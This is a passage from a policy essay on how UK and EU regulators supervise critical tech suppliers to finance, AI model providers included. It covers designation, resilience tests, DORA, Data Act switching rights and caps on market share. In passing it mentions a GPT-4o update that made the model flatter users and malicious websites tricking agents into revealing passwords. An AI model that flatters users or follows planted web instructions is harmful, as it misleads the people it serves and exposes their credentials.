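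The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) recommend which suppliers the Treasury should designate as critical. The supplier usually has three months to respond, and the Treasury expects to decide within another three. Parliament doesn't vote on the decision, and the Treasury can later reverse it.

The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They came five years after the committee's warning. The delay mattered less for cloud computing, where the leading companies rarely change, than it would for AI. In six months, about as long as one designation takes, Anthropic went from less than half of OpenAI's share of businesses on Ramp to first place.

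### What a designated supplier has to do

*Operational resilience* (2024), a joint statement by the Bank of England and the other two regulators, explains the duties. It assumes that incidents will happen and aims to make them rarer and less harmful.

Within three months of designation, a supplier has to send the regulators an assessment of how well it meets the rules, and then another every year. Within 12 months of designation, it has to map the staff, data, technology and subcontractors behind each critical service, write a plan for handling incidents, and run its first tests. For the four cloud companies, the three-month deadline was in October 2026 and the 12-month deadline is in July 2027.

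In a scenario test, the supplier assumes something has already gone wrong, such as a cyberattack or the loss of a data centre, and checks whether it can keep disruption to the service within a limit it set in advance. It must also rehearse its incident plan with a sample of its customers at least every two years. If a serious incident occurs, it must report to the regulators and affected firms in stages, ending with a final report.

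Suppliers must also assess, test and approve every change to a critical service before making it, and the regulators expect them to plan how to reverse it. The regulators had in mind changes like CrowdStrike's faulty file. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024) policy statement, published with the final rules, mentions lessons from the outage that file caused.

Regulators can demand information from a supplier, order it to do something or stop doing it, and punish breaches. These powers are the best argument for direct supervision, because a small bank has little hope of making Amazon explain how it tests its software, but a regulator acting for the whole sector can insist. The regime doesn't change banks' existing duties to check their own suppliers and prepare for failures.

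### AI providers and the British list

*Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a January report by Parliament's Treasury Committee, asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury replied in April that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

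On 17 November the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). It has not yet designated a company that mainly sells AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some AI models may be covered indirectly. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell models through their clouds, and a designated supplier has to manage the risks from any subcontractor that is essential to a critical service. If an OpenAI model were essential to such a service at Microsoft, Microsoft would have to include it in its map and risk checks. A bank that bought the same model directly from OpenAI would get no such protection. Outsiders may not be able to tell which models are covered, because the public designation names a company, while the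 Treasury specifies the relevant services in a letter to it.

BlackRock is the supplier on the list whose product comes closest to making judgments. Investment firms use its Aladdin platform to manage portfolios and measure risk, so an error in Aladdin's risk measurements could lead many of them to make the same mistake. However, the regulators supervise only the resilience of BlackRock's critical services, not the quality of its advice.

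There is a reasonable case for waiting to designate AI companies, since firms reported few critical uses of generative AI in 2025 and the Treasury wants to keep the list short. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, welcomed the July designations and said only that "there may come a time" to consider specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

But AI use is growing in the systems most important to firms' business, known as high-materiality systems. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of these systems. That figure isn't limited to language models, so it doesn't show how many firms depend on OpenAI or Anthropic. A review commissioned by the FCA also forecasts that much of the critical infrastructure of financial services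 will run on AI by 2030.

The Treasury would have to act well before the danger became obvious. If the regulators recommended an AI provider today, designation would take about six months and the first tests could come up to a year later. Banks could depend heavily on the provider for 18 months before anyone had tested it under the regime.

### The EU's list of 19 suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. In November 2025 the European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designated 19 suppliers as critical under it. The list includes the same four cloud groups as Britain's, along with Bloomberg, telecoms companies such as Orange and consulting firms such as Accenture. Like Britain's, it includes no company that mainly sells AI models.

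| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Designated suppliers | 9 (November 2026) | 19 (November 2025) |
| Who designates them | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice | The three European authorities |
| Main power over suppliers | Binding rules and orders | Inspections and recommendations |
| Must a foreign supplier set up a local company? | No | Yes, within 12 months |

DORA lets supervisors fine a supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection, but it doesn't let them order the supplier to follow their recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. If it leaves a serious risk in place, national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

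That threat is weaker against the suppliers that banks depend on most. Banks with no replacement ready could suffer more from losing the service than from the risk itself, and the supplier would know this. The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude even though it had called Anthropic a national security threat. British regulators can in principle avoid this problem by directly ordering a supplier to make repairs while banks keep using the service.

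DORA gives more weight to whether banks could leave a supplier. Its criteria for designating critical suppliers explicitly include whether a supplier has real alternatives and how hard it would be to move to them. Banks must also keep registers of their technology suppliers, consider concentration before signing important contracts, and prepare exit plans for critical functions. The European authorities used the registers to choose the 19 suppliers. Britain's regulators will begin collecting comparable reports on 18 March 2027.

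### Rules written for outages and faults in judgment

British regulators considered faults in AI models. They define disruption to include a drop in a service's quality and a service "not performing as intended". Their statement also describes many firms relying on the same AI model from a critical supplier, which could lead the firms to act alike or cause widespread harm if the model's performance worsened as conditions changed. A designated AI provider could therefore have duties that cover the quality of its model's output as well as the model's availability.

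The suggested tests fit outages much better than they fit a model that keeps answering but gets more answers wrong. They cover missing technology, corrupted data, unavailable buildings and staff, power cuts and failed updates. In most of these cases, somebody soon notices that something has stopped. The supplier's limit on disruption must include a measure of time, such as restoring the service within four hours. It can include other measures where appropriate, but a supplier that set only a time limit would learn little about whether its model had become less accurate.

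OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows how a provider could follow the rules on changes and still release a bad model. The company tested the update and could reverse it, but had no test for flattery.

A rule about services "not performing as intended" might not cover a model whose maker intended the wrong thing. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, did roughly what the company intended, judged by Epic's own definition of sepsis. The rule also might not cover herding, which can happen even when a model works correctly.

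Regulators could close part of this gap without a new law because they can already ask a supplier to test particular scenarios. A provider could run 10,000 cases with known answers before and after each update and treat a rise in errors above an agreed limit as an incident. If the error rate rose from 5% to 6%, the model would make about 100 more mistakes, which is more than chance is likely to explain. The hospital in the earlier example needed three weeks to notice a change of that size. Choosing the cases would be the hard part, since a test with no cases about flattery would have missed OpenAI's fault too.

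In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks in 2011 to guard against harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. Banks were expected to validate their models, including those they bought, and compare predictions with what later happened. These checks could catch bad outputs from a system that never went down, but each bank tested only its own models and would not necessarily see that many others had made the same mistake.

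The Bank of England issued similar principles for British banks in 2023, partly with AI in mind. Banks therefore check the quality of their models' outputs, while regulators check the resilience of the biggest suppliers. Nobody is clearly responsible for testing a shared model's outputs on behalf of every bank that uses it. The closest work so far is research that, according to Regulation Tomorrow, the Bank is doing with other countries to simulate when AI trading agents might herd.

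### Whether supervision protects the incumbents

Official supervision could make the largest suppliers even harder to compete with. A bank's risk committee may find it easier to approve a supplier that the Bank of England inspects than a small competitor that nobody inspects. If every committee reasoned this way, a policy meant to make concentration safer would lead to more concentration.

The regulators anticipated this objection. Their policy statement says that designation does not make a supplier more resilient or suitable than one without it, and the rules restrict what suppliers may say publicly about their status. The restrictions should stop suppliers from advertising designation as a seal of approval, but a cautious buyer could still see it as one. The regime is too new for anyone to have measured the effect.

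Because only designated suppliers have to pay the compliance costs, the rules could help new AI companies compete with their largest rivals. A new company doesn't have to write annual assessments or rehearse incidents with banks. This advantage would shrink if banks demanded the same documents from every supplier.

Suppliers and banks disagree about how much of this work is necessary. In the consultation on the rules, suppliers asked regulators to rely on their existing tests and certificates, while banks wanted more information and accountability. UK Finance (2024), the trade association for British banks, supported scenario tests but warned that detailed rules could stifle innovation and cause trouble for firms that work in several countries. Bloomberg, which is on both the British and European lists, has also asked for a coherent global approach.

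The total cost is still unclear. On 24 November 2026 the British regulators asked for views on how to recover the cost of their oversight, with responses due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If suppliers pay, they may pass some of the cost on to banks.

### Leaving a supplier under the EU's Data Act

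Supervision does not reduce customers' dependence on their suppliers, and governments and technology companies have been calling for more choice of suppliers. The EU launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative in June 2026, which the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen said should help Europe avoid "risky dependencies on single dominant suppliers" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). The British trade association techUK has argued that more choice of AI and cloud suppliers could help financial services grow (Business Quarter, *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies*, 2026).

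The EU's Data Act turns this aim into contract rights. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers "data processing services", which include most cloud computing. Unlike DORA, it isn't limited to finance, so hospitals and law firms can use it too.

Suppose a law firm decides on 1 March 2027 to leave a cloud service. The provider can't require more than two months' notice, so the switch can begin by 1 May. The provider then has 30 days to help the firm move, and must give it at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. The move could be finished by the end of June. If 30 days is not technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months but has to explain why. The firm can also ask for more time.

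When the Act began to apply, providers could charge customers no more than the cost of switching, and from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for it at all. They may still pass on the cost of transferring data to a second service used alongside the first. The Act therefore helps firms that want to change providers more than firms that want to use two at once.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing some of the duties for custom-made services and smaller providers. The exemptions would apply to contracts signed by 12 September 2025, so they would barely affect the rights of a firm that bought AI after that date.

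The Act's definition covers digital services that give customers on-demand access to a shared and adjustable pool of computing resources. It doesn't mention AI models, but a model that runs on its provider's servers and answers requests over the internet appears to fit, much as an online accounting program does. A provider could object that it sells answers and not computing, but this seems weak because customers of other online software don't manage the computers behind it either. Still, a customer can't be certain without a court ruling.

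Even if access to a model is covered, the customer's rights are limited. The strongest duty falls on providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, who must help a departing customer get a "materially comparable outcome" from the new service. Providers of other services mainly have to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a common format. They don't have to hand over trade secrets or intellectual property, which would normally include a model's parameters.

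### What can be moved

Some of what a customer builds around a model consists of ordinary files, but the rest depends on how one particular model behaves.

| | What the customer can take | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The files | Check that nothing is missing |
| Prompts | The text | Adjust the wording for the new model |
| Tool connections | Most of the code, if both providers support the same standard | Security approval and permissions |
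| Fine-tuning | The training examples | The training |
| Tested behaviour | The test cases | The tests |
| Staff skill | General habits of use | Learning the new model's mistakes |

Tool connections, which let a model search a firm's files or enter an appointment in a calendar, have become easier to move between providers because companies have begun to agree on standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, for example, gives AI systems a common way to connect to outside tools, so a hospital may be able to switch models without rebuilding the connection to its appointment system.

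Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on 20,000 discharge letters can take the letters to a competitor, but the changes that training made to the old model are useless in a different one. The hospital has to pay for the training again, and the result may be better or worse. It can only retrain this way if it has kept the letters and the doctors' corrections in a reusable form.

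Testing is probably the slowest part of switching models carefully. Suppose the hospital's current model is wrong in 2% of cases, and doctors want an 80% chance of noticing if the replacement is wrong in 3%. They would need about 3,800 cases for each model, by a standard formula. At five minutes per answer, checking the new model alone would take one doctor about eight weeks of full-time work. The Data Act's normal 30 days might be enough to move the files but not to find out whether the new model is safe.

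Switching rights are therefore most useful to firms that keep their own test cases, training examples and records of errors, because those firms can start testing a competitor's model before they give notice. A firm that leaves all of these with its provider may have the same legal rights but be much less able to use them.

### AI agents as translators between systems

Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that AI will remove many of these barriers whether or not dominant companies cooperate. An AI agent, a system that uses a language model to operate other software, can read two data formats, work out which fields correspond and write a program to convert one to the other. If a company offers no interface for exporting data, the agent can open its website and copy the information as a person would.

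Connecting two products used to take engineers weeks, and many connections were never worth the expense. Dominant companies also had a reason to keep their systems closed, because customers who couldn't move their data were less likely to leave. Marro and Torr think AI agents weaken both barriers, because they make connections cheap to build and closed interfaces less effective at keeping customers in. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the best agents' success rate rose from about 9% in March 2023 to about 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people.

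The argument is persuasive for documents and records but less so for tested behaviour, because an agent that converts every file perfectly still can't make a new model respond like the old one. Agents could help run the tests, but people would have to confirm the answers, especially if the agent shared the new model's blind spots. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* is a position paper that offers evidence of what agents can do, but not of how many customers have left a supplier because of them.

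Marro and Torr discuss several dangers themselves. An agent may match the wrong fields or omit one without reporting an error. If an agent moved two million hospital entries and got 99.9% right, 2,000 would be wrong, and one of those might record a dose in milligrams that should be in micrograms. Malicious websites can also trick agents into revealing passwords. Many companies' terms of service forbid automated access, so a hospital that relied on an agent to extract its records could face a legal dispute.

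Dependence could also shift from the record system or cloud to the AI agent that connects a hospital's software. If most hospitals used the same company's agent, that company could favour its business partners, and one mistake in the agent's translations could corrupt records across those hospitals. Marro and Torr recommend open-source agents, shared standards and public records of how agents choose between services. They see these measures as a complement to regulation, which they doubt will arrive before dominant companies are entrenched.

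### Shared standards and crowded exits

Interoperability rules are costly to comply with because providers have to build export tools, rewrite contracts and keep up with new standards. The Data Act places most of these duties on small providers as well as large ones, so it could burden the challengers it is supposed to help. American health rules also require standard interfaces, yet Epic's share of hospital beds has continued to grow.

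Shared standards can also spread faults. If every AI product connects to patient records through the same protocol, a security flaw in that protocol could expose hospitals that had deliberately chosen different models. A written standard is less dangerous than a single piece of software that everybody copies, because separate teams can implement it in their own way. But Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately from one specification, and many made the same mistakes.

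When customers can switch easily, one provider's failure can overload another. Suppose provider A handles 60% of a profession's work, B handles 20% and several small companies handle the rest. If A fails and all its customers turn to B, B's workload quadruples within minutes, and B may fail as well. British rules call for a critical supplier to check whether its own backup site could cope with a sudden spike in demand, but not whether its competitors could.

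Customers who are free to switch may also all choose the same product. If one model is clearly the best for reading scans and every hospital can switch to it in a day, most of them probably will. This would end domain lock-in but could make the monoculture more complete. Switching rights protect customers from high prices and neglect and make it easier to escape a known fault, but they do much less to protect against a fault that nobody has noticed.

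### A limit on one provider's share

Creel and Hellman, whose objection to uniform hiring decisions appeared earlier, suggest the more drastic remedy of barring any one company's algorithm from dominating a sector. This would limit concentration directly and keep other providers in business, with their own customers, revenue and data. Supervisors and departing customers both need these competitors, since a right to switch is of little use without another provider.

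Arthur's model of two technologies shows how a cap on market share might leave users worse off. Suppose 1,000 people have adopted A or B, each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's payoff, and a law limits A to 60% of them. Those among the 400 B users who naturally prefer B each get 210 from it (10 + 0.5 × 400), but could have had 306 from A (6 + 0.5 × 600). If the government lifted the cap, everyone who arrived afterwards would choose A. The cap would therefore have to be permanent, and it would hurt users most in the markets most likely to tip towards a single technology. If the benefits of adoption stopped growing early, both technologies would survive without a cap.

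Those payoffs leave out the harm from a mass failure, which is the reason for having a cap. With the cap, a fault in A would affect 600 people instead of nearly 1,000. Whether that protection is worth the loss depends on how often such faults happen and how much worse they are when they affect everyone at once. Nobody has good estimates of either for a profession that uses AI.

A regulator would also have to decide what to count. A limit on applications would miss the 25 drafting tools in the earlier example that all call the same model. A limit on companies would miss models from different companies that make nearly identical errors, as Google's and Writer's did in the tests of shared mistakes. Three providers with a third of the market each would satisfy almost any limit, even if all three had trained their models on the outputs of the same larger model.

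A provider that reached its limit would have to turn customers away. It would probably keep the most profitable ones, leaving small clinics with whatever remained. It would also have less reason to cut prices or improve its product, since it couldn't gain more customers. And if its model was the most accurate, patients at the other hospitals would get more wrong diagnoses in an ordinary year. In hiring, Hedden and Raghavan's argument about the fixed number of jobs weakens the case further.

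A milder rule could use the same measurement. If one model handled more than, say, 40% of a critical task such as approving payments, regulators would have to consider supervising its provider and check whether banks had a tested replacement. Regulators would need to know which model each bank used for which task. The reports that British firms must begin filing in March 2027 could supply some of that information if they identify the model behind each product as well as the company that sold it.
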